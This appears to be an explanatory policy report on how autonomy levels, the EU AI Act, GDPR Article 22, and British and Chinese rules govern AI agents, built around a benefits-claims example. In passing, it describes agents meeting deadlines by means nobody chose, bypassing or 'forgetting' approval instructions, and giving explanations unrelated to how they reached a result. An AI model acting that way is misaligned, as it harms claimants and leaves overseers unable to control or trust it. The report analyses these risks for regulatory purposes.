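# How regulation and procurement rules shape the deployment of autonomous AI agents

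## What does it mean to give an AI agent autonomy, and who decides how much it gets?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and taking actions, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Businesses and public bodies already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software. How much an agent may do before a person has to agree is an engineering, legal and commercial question. Legislatures ban some uses of AI and set requirements for others. Courts and regulators decide who is responsible for damage. Governments, which buy a great deal of software, can also use procurement (the purchase of goods and services by a public body under set rules) to impose conditions that no general law contains. These rules and decisions affect an agent indirectly, through the people who train it, connect it to other systems, buy it and switch it on.

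The term has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, set two company definitions side by side: OpenAI's stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on someone's behalf, Anthropic's that a language model directs its own process and choice of tools. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, use a test that is easier to apply. An agent runs in a loop: it plans how to make progress, acts on its environment, observes the result and goes round again. A system without that loop does not count. Inside the loop a language model does the planning, and a layer of ordinary software around it, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back. The harness is also where a developer can put a checkpoint, at which the loop halts until a person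 agrees. ("Plans" here describes a pattern of output; Reid and colleagues attach no claim of human-like understanding to it.)

### Capability, autonomy and scope of action

Discussions of AI agents often conflate capability, autonomy and scope of action. Capability is what an agent can complete successfully, autonomy is how far it acts without a person's involvement, and scope of action is what it can reach and change, such as data, money and other systems. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) calls scope of action "agency", while the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls it "action-space".

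An agent's autonomy and scope can easily vary independently. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs continuously in the background without supervision but has only a calculator as a tool, which gives it a lot of autonomy and almost no scope. IMDA makes a similar comparison between two software engineering agents. One may search and read any file to diagnose a fault but can't change anything, while the other may browse the web and modify files but needs a person's approval at each step. The second agent can do more damage with a single action, but a person must approve that action first.

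Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, divide scope into its own five steps: working only from supplied text; using safe local tools; reading outside sources; taking actions that are easy to undo, such as writing drafts; and taking actions that are hard to undo, such as making payments and final entries in an official record. They treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. A supervisor's approval does not make a payment to the wrong person any easier to recover.

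Capability and autonomy are harder to distinguish, partly because some researchers measure capability and call it autonomy. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's "autonomy level" as the highest task complexity at which its success rate still clears a chosen threshold. This measure is useful to have before delegating work, but it describes what the agent could do alone, not whether anyone allows it to.

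### One benefits agent at five levels

A benefits agency might buy an agent to handle claims. The agent would have to read each claim, ask the claimant for missing documents, and pay or reject the claim. To do this, it could read the claim file and the income register, send letters, write to the case record and instruct the payment system. In everything that follows, the model and tools stay the same and only the caseworker's role changes. This is also how Feng and colleagues build their scale. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name each level after what the user still has to do.

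At level 1 the caseworker is an operator. She opens the claim, decides what to check and in what order, and asks the agent to do particular tasks, such as adding up six months of pay slips or finding the rule on student income. The agent may suggest an action, but it does not take that action until she approves.

At Level 2, she is a collaborator. She and the agent share a plan that she can rewrite, and they work in parallel. For example, the agent writes to the claimant for a missing tenancy agreement while she works out who belongs to the household. She can edit its work or take over the task at any moment, so the software has to show her the agent's progress and let control pass back and forth between them.

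At level 3, the agent leads and the caseworker acts as a consultant. The agent works through the claim over hours or days and consults her when a question requires her knowledge or judgment, such as whether a former partner at the same address is still part of the household. She can pause the agent and request changes, but she may not be able to edit its work directly or take over.

At level 4, she is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. It assembles the case, reaches a result, and stops before it issues a payment or sends a rejection. The agency can specify in advance which actions need her signature. Instead of answering open questions, as a consultant does at level 3, she accepts or refuses a finished answer. This arrangement, in which a person must agree before an action takes effect, is human approval, though lawyers and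 engineers often call it "human in the loop".

At level 5 the agent pays and rejects claims by itself. The caseworker can only read the activity logs and use an emergency switch that stops everything. If a document never arrives, the agent finds a way to proceed without it. This is a strict form of "human on the loop" monitoring, in which a person watches and can stop the agent but does not approve each action. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They see a place for it in tasks so complex that human intervention would make the result worse, and in closed environments, where mistakes cannot reach the outside world as they can from a benefits office.

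IMDA adapted Feng and colleagues' five-level scale into one with four levels. An agent that needs approval before every payment would be at level 4 on the original scale, but probably at level 2 on IMDA's. A contract that caps an agent at "level 3" therefore means little unless it names the scale.

An agent can also operate at different levels for different tasks. Dayos, an automation company whose case study IMDA published, scored its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, now go through without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The benefits agency could similarly put reminder letters at level 5, payments at level 4 and rejections at level 3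 or lower.

The scale measures only the user's involvement, which leaves a gap that matters particularly for public bodies. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, so the "approver" could be another agent, which would not satisfy a rule that requires a person's approval. The scale also omits the claimant. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls someone in that position the recipient, who experiences the system's action without having had any part in producing it. A claimant may receive the same letter whether the agent operates at level 1 or level 5.

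### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that someone chooses an agent's level of autonomy, and that the level does not simply rise with capability. To show this, Feng and colleagues sketch five versions of the same agent handling the same request. The agent is a frontier model that can operate a computer, with tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, and the user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 5, it delivers a finished report with its own data analysis. A capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-scoped task.

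These are thought experiments, but a conceptual point hardly needs more. The point matters for law because, if somebody chooses an agent's level of autonomy, a statute or a contract can regulate that choice. If autonomy came automatically with capability, a government that wanted less of it could only hold back the models. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose could also regulate the choice, by capping the level at which an agent may operate.

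Safin and Balta argue that in regulated work, nobody can set an agent's autonomy and scope independently of each other. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances a person has to catch an error, so it needs a narrower scope to operate reliably. An agency that insists on a wide scope has to add human oversight back. The trade-off also depends on the model's capability, since a task that needs approval under a weaker model may run safely unattended under a stronger one. Safin and Balta draw the trade-off as a set of curves but state that the curves are not based on a formal relationship, so it is a reasoned expectation that has not yet been measured.

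Feng and colleagues' proposed test also blurs their own distinction between autonomy and competence. They would first run an agent with no help, then add user involvement round by round until it clears a success threshold, and assign its level from there. An agent that runs unattended and gets half its cases wrong is at level 5 by their definition, because nobody is involved, but it would fail the unassisted round and be assigned a lower level. This is the kind of agent the benefits agency needs to worry about, and the test would give it a reassuringly low autonomy level.

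### Goal autonomy and solution autonomy

Reed and colleagues, a group at Queen Mary University of London working with funding from Microsoft, divide autonomy differently, into goal autonomy and solution autonomy, a distinction they take from earlier work on agents as systems. In their account, only the human user has goal autonomy, the power to decide what to achieve. The user grants the agent solution autonomy, which lets it choose how to achieve the goal and revise its methods as new information comes in.

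The benefits agency sets a goal, such as deciding claims correctly within three weeks, but the agent chooses which documents to ask for, in what order to consult the registers, and how many reminders to send before it treats a claim as abandoned. Those choices can determine who gets paid. Suppose the agent starts routinely sending a third request for documents, after which many claimants give up. It would be meeting its deadline in a way that nobody at the agency chose. For this reason, Reed and colleagues think the comparison with employees, whose employers are already responsible for their acts, is limited. An agent may reach its goal by means that no one expected, its behaviour can drift as interactions accumulate, and its later explanation may be unrelated to how it reached the result.

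The agency sets the goal at all five levels. Solution autonomy grows from level 1, where the caseworker does the planning, to level 3, where the agent does most of it. After level 3, the larger change is the removal of human checks. An agent can also run unsupervised with hardly any solution autonomy if the agency makes it follow a fixed procedure. IMDA treats both the latitude in an agent's instructions and the degree of human involvement as components of autonomy. A rule can therefore require a signature without limiting the agent's choice of method, or prescribe the method without requiring anyone to supervise the agent.

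Goals and means are probably harder to separate than Reed and colleagues suggest. The goal "decide claims correctly" does not specify how to weigh a wrongful payment against a wrongful refusal. If the agency has not decided that, the agent's behaviour will in effect decide it, and the agent will have set part of the goal without anyone giving it that authority.

### Who sets the level

No single party decides how much autonomy an agent gets. Reed and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the developer, who trains the model, through firms that adapt it, to the organisation that uses it. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under their own name, and the deployer is whoever uses it under their own authority in the course of their work. The benefits agency is a deployer in this sense. In industry, "deployer"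 often means a firm that adapts the model, for which "integrator" is less ambiguous.

An agent's autonomy depends partly on how its model was trained, before anyone configures it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing rather than making assumptions. The company reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more. This is a developer's account of its own product, and training makes a behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. IMDA advises organisations to enforce approvals through the system itself where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction that exists only in its prompt. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, users cannot tell from the interaction whether an agent's restraint is guaranteed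 by code, depends on the model, or is absent by default.

The integrator decides which tools the agent gets and where the harness stops it. Safin and Balta point out that the same model may have read-only access to a database in one deployment and write access in another. An integrator can also restrict what a tool does, for example by making the payment system refuse any sum above a limit, or have the agent's decisions saved in the record as drafts until someone commits them. The customer makes some of these choices. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents that businesses build on HubSpot's platform. The business chooses during set-up whether actions need approval. They do by default, but agents that start automatically on an event can run without it. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product of platform and customer, in which neither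 fully controls or can see the other's contribution.

A buyer can set limits on an agent through the contract. The benefits agency can list the decisions that stay with its staff, demand a log of every tool call, and require notice before the supplier changes the model. IMDA recommends that organisations use the contract to clarify obligations on security, performance and data protection, and that they narrow the use or look for another solution where a vendor's controls fall short. Reed and colleagues are less hopeful about contracts, because suppliers guard confidential information, buyers may not know what to ask for, and a supplier has good reason to resist promises about actions it cannot predict.

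Users also help decide how much autonomy an agent gets. In Anthropic's chat and desktop products, a user can mark an action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so that Claude can read a calendar freely but has to ask before sending an invitation. Because people sometimes tune out repeated prompts, the company's coding tool, Claude Code, also offers a mode in which the user reviews and approves a whole plan once. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users shift towards approving actions automatically. An agent can therefore end up with more autonomy than the buyer intended.

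### The state's instruments

A government configures an agent only when it is the customer, but it can set binding rules for all the other parties. Regulators have refused to accept autonomy as an excuse. Reed and colleagues recount how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, holding that whoever deploys a decision-making system and uses its output is responsible for the result. An agent that also paid and rejected claims would do much more than this system, which scored applicants.

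| Instrument | What it acts on | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | A use of AI, however closely people supervise it | Before deployment |
| Duties | The conduct of providers and deployers, such as testing, record-keeping and suspension when a risk appears | Before deployment and during use |
| Required human review | The step between the agent's result and its effect on someone | During use |
| Purchase conditions | The supplier of a public body, through the contract | Before deployment, with terms that run on during use |
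| Certificates and staged permits | A particular system in a particular setting; a staged permit widens as the system shows a good record | Before deployment, with renewal or widening during use |
| Liability | Who pays for damage | After harm |

One law can combine several of these controls. The AI Act prohibits some uses, requires high-risk systems to pass tests before use, and obliges the organisations that use them to monitor them and suspend use if risks emerge. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up certification for self-driving vehicles and their operators. Ministers must frame the safety principles so that an authorised vehicle is at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. There is no comparable standard of competence for caseworkers or for most other office work.

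Only some of the instruments directly limit autonomy itself. Required human review keeps the benefits agent at level 4 or below for the decisions it covers, and a certificate that names a level would also limit autonomy. A ban on automated rejections, or a contract that withholds access to the payment system, narrows the agent's scope of action but doesn't change its autonomy within that scope. Liability sets neither the level nor the scope, and it limits autonomy only to the extent that the developer or the agency expects to pay and lowers the level beforehand.

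## What do European and British law require of an AI agent?

The AI Act covers agents, although it entered into force in August 2024, before they were widely used, and has no chapter on them. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that writes letters and instructs a payment system easily meets this definition. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its official help site, confirms that the existing definitions cover agents, which are not a separate category. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

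Some of the AI Act's duties apply to every agent. Since February 2025, nobody may sell or use one that harmfully manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. Since 2 August 2026, providers of agents that deal with the public have also had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. The expensive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the companies that train the underlying models have further duties. Data protection law also applies, and for a benefits agency it limits autonomy more than the AI Act does.

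### Classification by intended purpose

A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers eight areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice. It also includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

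In the examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a system's autonomy has little effect on whether it is high-risk. A system that decides claims by itself is high-risk, but so is one that only recommends a result to a case handler, one that flags suspicious applications for a person to investigate, and a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim. Software that translates applications, or that summarises medical reports which the case handler must then review, falls under an exemption for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks.

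On this reading, the benefits agent is high-risk at all five levels. Even at level 1, where the caseworker directs everything, she asks it to find the rule on student income for the claim in front of her, which is close to the Commission's chatbot example. To avoid the high-risk rules, an agency would have to cut the agent's tasks, since adding a signature would not change its classification.

Classification by purpose works less well for agents not built for a particular job, since the same office agent can book travel and assess claims. In *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis of how well the Act suits such systems, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that it was unsettled whether a provider could avoid the high-risk rules by describing its product's purpose narrowly. Draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 largely settle the question. Under the draft, a general-purpose system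 counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the rest of that material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Providers of general agents would then have to either accept the high-risk duties or take the presumably cheaper option of writing the exclusion into all their material.

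### What a high-risk agent's provider and deployer must do

The provider has most of the obligations. It must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, prepare technical documentation, build in automatic logging, write usable instructions, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, the provider must assess whether it meets these requirements, usually without an outside assessor, and register it in an EU database.

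The agency, as deployer, has fewer duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, it must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor its operation, keep its logs for at least six months, report risks and incidents, and inform the people whose cases it helps to decide. As a public body, the agency must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it starts, and a claimant can demand a clear explanation of the agent's role in the decision. The Act does not explicitly require the logs to contain every tool call, so an agency that wants to reconstruct why the agent sent a third reminder and then closed the case should include that requirement in the contract.

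Some of these duties are hard to apply to an agent's work. Accuracy presupposes a right answer, but Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, equity and local priorities conflict and no single allocation is plainly correct. Accuracy is easier to judge for benefit claims, because the law usually defines who is entitled to what. But the agent also chooses which documents to request and when to stop waiting for them, and an accuracy rate for final decisions would not measure those choices.

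### Article 14 and the five levels

The Act comes closest to regulating autonomy in Article 14, on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

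Article 14 does not explicitly prohibit any level of autonomy. It requires that a person be able to intervene, which is weaker than requiring a person's approval beforehand. It requires prior approval only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in a crowd. In that case, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

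An agent at level 4 or below can therefore comply if its interface is good enough. Compliance is doubtful for a benefits agent at level 5 in the strict form that Feng and colleagues describe. The list includes the power to reverse a decision, and a caseworker who can only read logs and switch everything off cannot reverse one wrong rejection. The list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that the emergency switch is enough, but that argument would be hard to win when someone's rent is at stake. If the agency lets caseworkers reopen single cases, however, the agent can go on deciding thousands of claims without anyone approving them in advance.

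Gardhouse and colleagues think that Article 14 rests on a naive picture of control. An automatic kill switch works only if someone can specify beforehand what should trigger it, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may do harm that matches no trigger. Rolling back requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist once the agent has transferred money out of an account. They also find that the provider must design and describe oversight measures, but no provision clearly obliges the deployer to implement them.

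The gap is probably narrower than they suggest. The provider must describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, and the deployer must follow those instructions, so an agency that ignored a prescribed review step would be in breach. But a provider that wants to sell unattended processing has little reason to prescribe a demanding review, and the agency need not do more than the instructions require.

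### Decisions without a human: GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards.

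A rejected claim clearly has legal effects. No contract is involved, and a claimant who needs the money to live on can hardly consent freely, so an agency that wants level 5 needs a statute. Some countries have one, such as Germany, whose social code allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision when nothing about the case gives reason for an official to handle it.

The courts have read Article 22 broadly. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, a German credit agency had calculated a score and a lender had refused a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, and that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it. In April 2023, the Amsterdam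 Court of Appeal had found that the staff who supposedly reviewed the removal of Uber drivers from the platform had little more than symbolic involvement. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a woman refused a cheap mobile phone contract after a credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough.

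This matters at level 4, where the agent prepares a finished decision and the caseworker accepts or refuses it. If she approves hundreds a day without opening the file, a court could well treat the decisions as solely automated. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that reviewers will at some point rubber-stamp what the system suggests. SCHUFA involved two separate companies, so it is less certain how far its reasoning applies to an official who signs a draft from her own office's agent. Even so, the ruling points against accepting signatures given without independent judgment. The AI Act has no rule on whether she must sign at all.

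### When the agency adds tools or the agent calls other agents

In the example, the software company that sells the benefits agent is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The agency would be both if it built the agent itself on a bought model and put it into service under its own name.

A deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system after purchase. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* summary, this happens if it puts its own brand on such a system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or the intended purpose. Suppose the agent was sold to assess claims and draft decisions. If the agency connects it to another income register of a kind the supplier's documentation anticipates,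 the agency should remain a deployer. If the agency gives it write access to the payment system, which nobody assessed, the agency has probably become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, notes that the Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until they appear, an agency that changes what its agent can do cannot be sure whether it has become the provider.

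The worst case arises when the agency tells a general office agent to decide claims, which changes the system's purpose and makes the agency a provider. Under the amended Act, the original supplier must normally then help by handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But none of this applies if the supplier clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, an exclusion that the draft guidelines encourage suppliers to write. The agency would then have to meet all of a provider's duties for a system whose inner workings it cannot inspect.

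The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool or service used in it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs. Tools made public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. Providers can sign agreements with suppliers they choose in advance, but an agent that picks a translation agent or a document checker while it is running may reach a supplier that has not signed one. The simplest way to comply is to limit the agent to an approved list of suppliers, which narrows its scope of action but does not reduce its autonomy. Gardhouse and colleagues regard third-party tools as perhaps the most difficult gap in the Act, because their makers are neither model providers nor system providers and are bound mainly by contract. The 2026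 amendment makes these contracts somewhat more enforceable, since failing to comply with the cooperation duties can now lead to a fine.

### Separate duties for the model

An agent is usually built on a general-purpose model, whose developer has obligations regardless of what the agent does. The developer must document the model and give firms that build on it the information they need for their own compliance. If the model could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk. The Commission notes that a model's level of autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk.

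A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the detail. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must test models in conditions that bring out their capabilities, including with tools and surrounding software, so testing single answers in a chat window is not enough. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. They add that the code gives little guidance on overseeing an agent once it is running, and mentions neither oversight protocols nor model-level emergency stops. They also write that following the code creates a presumption of conformity with the Act. The recitals of the 2026 amendment contradict this, although developers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

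Compliance with these duties would not show whether the benefits agency's agent applies the household rules correctly, because the duties concern much larger dangers than a few thousand wrongly refused claims.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July.

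| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency towards people who deal with AI; most enforcement powers |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for public authorities' older high-risk systems to comply |

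The recitals give three practical reasons: the technical standards explaining how providers can comply were late, many member states had not set up their authorities, and compliance was proving costlier than expected. The Commission had originally proposed to start the duties once standards and guidance were available. According to CERRE, Parliament and the member states' governments chose fixed dates instead, so further delay to the standards will not automatically postpone the duties.

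One objection to the delay is that it falls in the years when agencies are buying their first agents. Another is that a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and one unit sold before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a benefits agency that installs an agent in November 2027 could still run it for more than two and a half years without the high-risk duties. It is unclear how much this matters for agents, because suppliers often replace the underlying model, and a new model may well count as a significant design change.

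The main reason for the postponement, that the standards were late, is awkward because the committee that drafts them draws its members largely from industry. Its delay helped postpone the obligations of the same companies that dominate it. Still, enforcing duties that nobody had yet explained how to meet would mostly have produced paperwork. The postponement is also only partial. The National Law Review warns companies against reading it as a general pause, and Article 22 of the GDPR has applied to automated benefit decisions throughout.

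### Can the regulators keep up?

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act applies to agents, but they argue that it fits agents badly because its drafters assumed a product whose risks someone can assess at a fixed point and trace to a known party. An agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it receives later. They therefore argue that the institutions around the Act are too weak at monitoring, too dependent on industry and too poorly resourced.

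Gardhouse and colleagues argue that authorities need to see how agents behave on a continuing basis, but mostly see what providers report before sale and in periodic updates. Incident reports help less than they might, because a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and either can be hard to show when the harm arises from the interaction of the model, a tool and a setting. The Act does require monitoring after sale. Providers must collect data on how their systems perform, and deployers must monitor the systems and keep logs, but that information stays with the companies and agencies unless an authority asks for it. The Omnibus moved the law further in the direction that Gardhouse and colleagues criticise, by replacing the Commission's power to impose a common template for providers' monitoring plans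 with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027.

Their second argument is about self-regulation. Providers classify their own systems and usually certify their own compliance, against standards that describe how to measure accuracy but set no pass mark. To show that classification is difficult, Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. But that study dates from March 2023, when the Act was still a draft and the Commission had not yet produced its worked examples, so the share is probably lower now. It is also hard to see how legislators in 2024 could have set a sensible pass mark for agents that did not yet exist. If they choose to, national authorities can overrule a provider's classification, inspect premises unannounced, demand data sets and in some cases source code, and order a system off the market.

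Whether they can use those powers depends on staff, and the criticism is strongest on this point. The AI Office had about 125 people in late 2025, in six units, two of which deal with the rules for agents. METR, a private organisation that evaluates almost only the risks of agents built on the most capable models, employed 30. Senior technical posts at the AI Office pay roughly $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and up to $340,000 at METR. The headcounts are only loosely comparable because a regulator can buy evaluations from others, and the Commission has put out a tender that includes testing the safety and security of agents. But a regulator still needs people who can judge the evaluations it buys. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the office adequate resources but leaves the amount to be decided in the ordinary budget.

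The amendment also expands the AI Office's role. If the company that trained the model also built the benefits agent, the office now generally supervises that company as provider, while the agency remains under its national authority. If a different firm built the agent, the national authority supervises both the firm and the agency, and the AI Office supervises only the model. The high-risk duties are still a year away, so nobody has tested this division on a real case.

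### Britain

Britain has no general AI statute, so an agent falls under whatever law governs the activity it carries out. For a benefits agency this is chiefly data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved that law away from the EU's by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with looser rules on automated decisions. A decision now counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. Such decisions are generally lawful if the organisation informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention if they want it. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that rest on sensitive data, such as health records.

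A British agency could thus let its agent operate at level 5 when rejecting claims that depend on income, with a caseworker available afterwards. To do the same for a disability claim based on medical reports, it would need explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest. The Social Security Act 1998 already allowed a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer was responsible for its operation, although Parliament is unlikely to have considered a computer that chooses its own method.

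The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on AI agents on 9 March 2026. Consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive practices whether a trader's employee or its software carries them out, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA the power to fine offenders up to 10% of worldwide turnover without first going to court. A shop could be fined if its agent invents a refund policy, but a benefits office mostly could not, because it does not trade with its claimants. On 31 March, four British regulators published a joint paper on agents with its own five-step scale, which adds another possible meaning to "level 3" in British contracts that cap an agent at that level.

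Financial regulation ties responsibility to people most directly, since its senior managers regime makes named individuals answerable for parts of a firm's business. The Financial Conduct Authority's Mills Review (2026), which Reed and colleagues discuss, concedes that delegating work to agents may leave the regulator unable to identify who was responsible, or leave the responsible person without meaningful control. Reed and colleagues think British and EU regulation both have this problem. Holding someone accountable makes sense if they know about a risk and can control it, but the user of an agent often lacks both that knowledge and that control. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential or not realise that they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when several firms' components are used together. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but extend regulation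 to firms further up the supply chain, in proportion to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. The EU has begun to do this by placing duties on model developers and suppliers, while Britain still mostly regulates the firm or agency that uses the agent.

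## How do the United States, China and Singapore govern agents?

In 2026 China and Singapore each published a national framework for AI agents, and the United States joined its allies in issuing security guidance on them. None of these documents is binding. The American laws that carry fines, in California, New York and Illinois, apply to the companies that train the most capable models. They impose no duties on a benefits agency that buys an agent. This section compares the three countries on what an agent may do without human involvement and whom its developer or user must notify.

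### China's three groups of decisions

On 8 May 2026 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents jointly with the economic planning commission and the industry ministry. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, presents them as part of a wider push to spread AI through the economy. Much of the text is industrial policy, including 19 areas in which the government wants agents used. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the text in full.

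One short item deals directly with autonomy and calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make by itself. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent must stay within what the user authorised.

The Opinions do not assign a single decision to any of these groups, so it is unclear whether an agent may make a payment, delete a file or approve a loan without asking. It is also unclear what counts as authorisation. If a caseworker authorises each payment, the benefits agent is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. If she authorises all payments once, on the day the agency installs the agent, it is at level 5 until somebody stops it. In *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives*, a commentary on the Opinions, the lawyer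 Meng observes that authorisation is often no more than a grant of system permissions, after which an agent may read documents and passwords that nobody mentioned. The meaning of "final say" is just as unclear, since it could mean approving an action beforehand or only being able to reverse it later.

A further difficulty for public bodies is that the Opinions protect users. In a benefits office, the user is presumably the caseworker or the agency, and giving either the final say does not help a claimant whom the AI agent has wrongly refused. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which is binding, does protect her. It requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. A person can demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects her, and can refuse to accept it if no human took part. This is close to Article 22 of the GDPR, except that the claimant has to object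 herself.

### Filing and testing in sensitive sectors

The Opinions also sort agents by where they are used. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the internet regulator and the sector's own regulator are to decide which uses to allow, and to apply measures such as filing (registering details of a system with the authorities), testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

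As with the EU's list of high-risk uses, whether stricter rules apply depends on the setting and the agent's possible effects. An agent that only makes suggestions to a doctor could face filing and testing, while one that runs an office calendar unattended would not. The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors, but Geopolitechs expects agents in finance, medicine, the courts and government approvals to face the stricter treatment. The 19 areas where the government wants agents nevertheless include social insurance and "assisted" administrative approval. The word "assisted" suggests that an official still signs the approval, but the Opinions do not explicitly require this.

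### How binding the Chinese framework is

The Opinions contain no effective date and no penalties, and they mostly instruct the authorities to work out rules. Meng calls them a policy document, and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes them as high-level opinions. The filing, testing and recalls are measures for regulators to introduce, so a company that skips them does not yet break the Opinions. It may well have to file anyway under older rules, which cover recommendation algorithms and generative AI services that can influence public opinion. Some reports overstate the Opinions' legal force. Forkast, a trade publication, describes them as binding since 15 July 2026, but that is when a different instrument, the Interim Measures on humanlike AI services, took effect.

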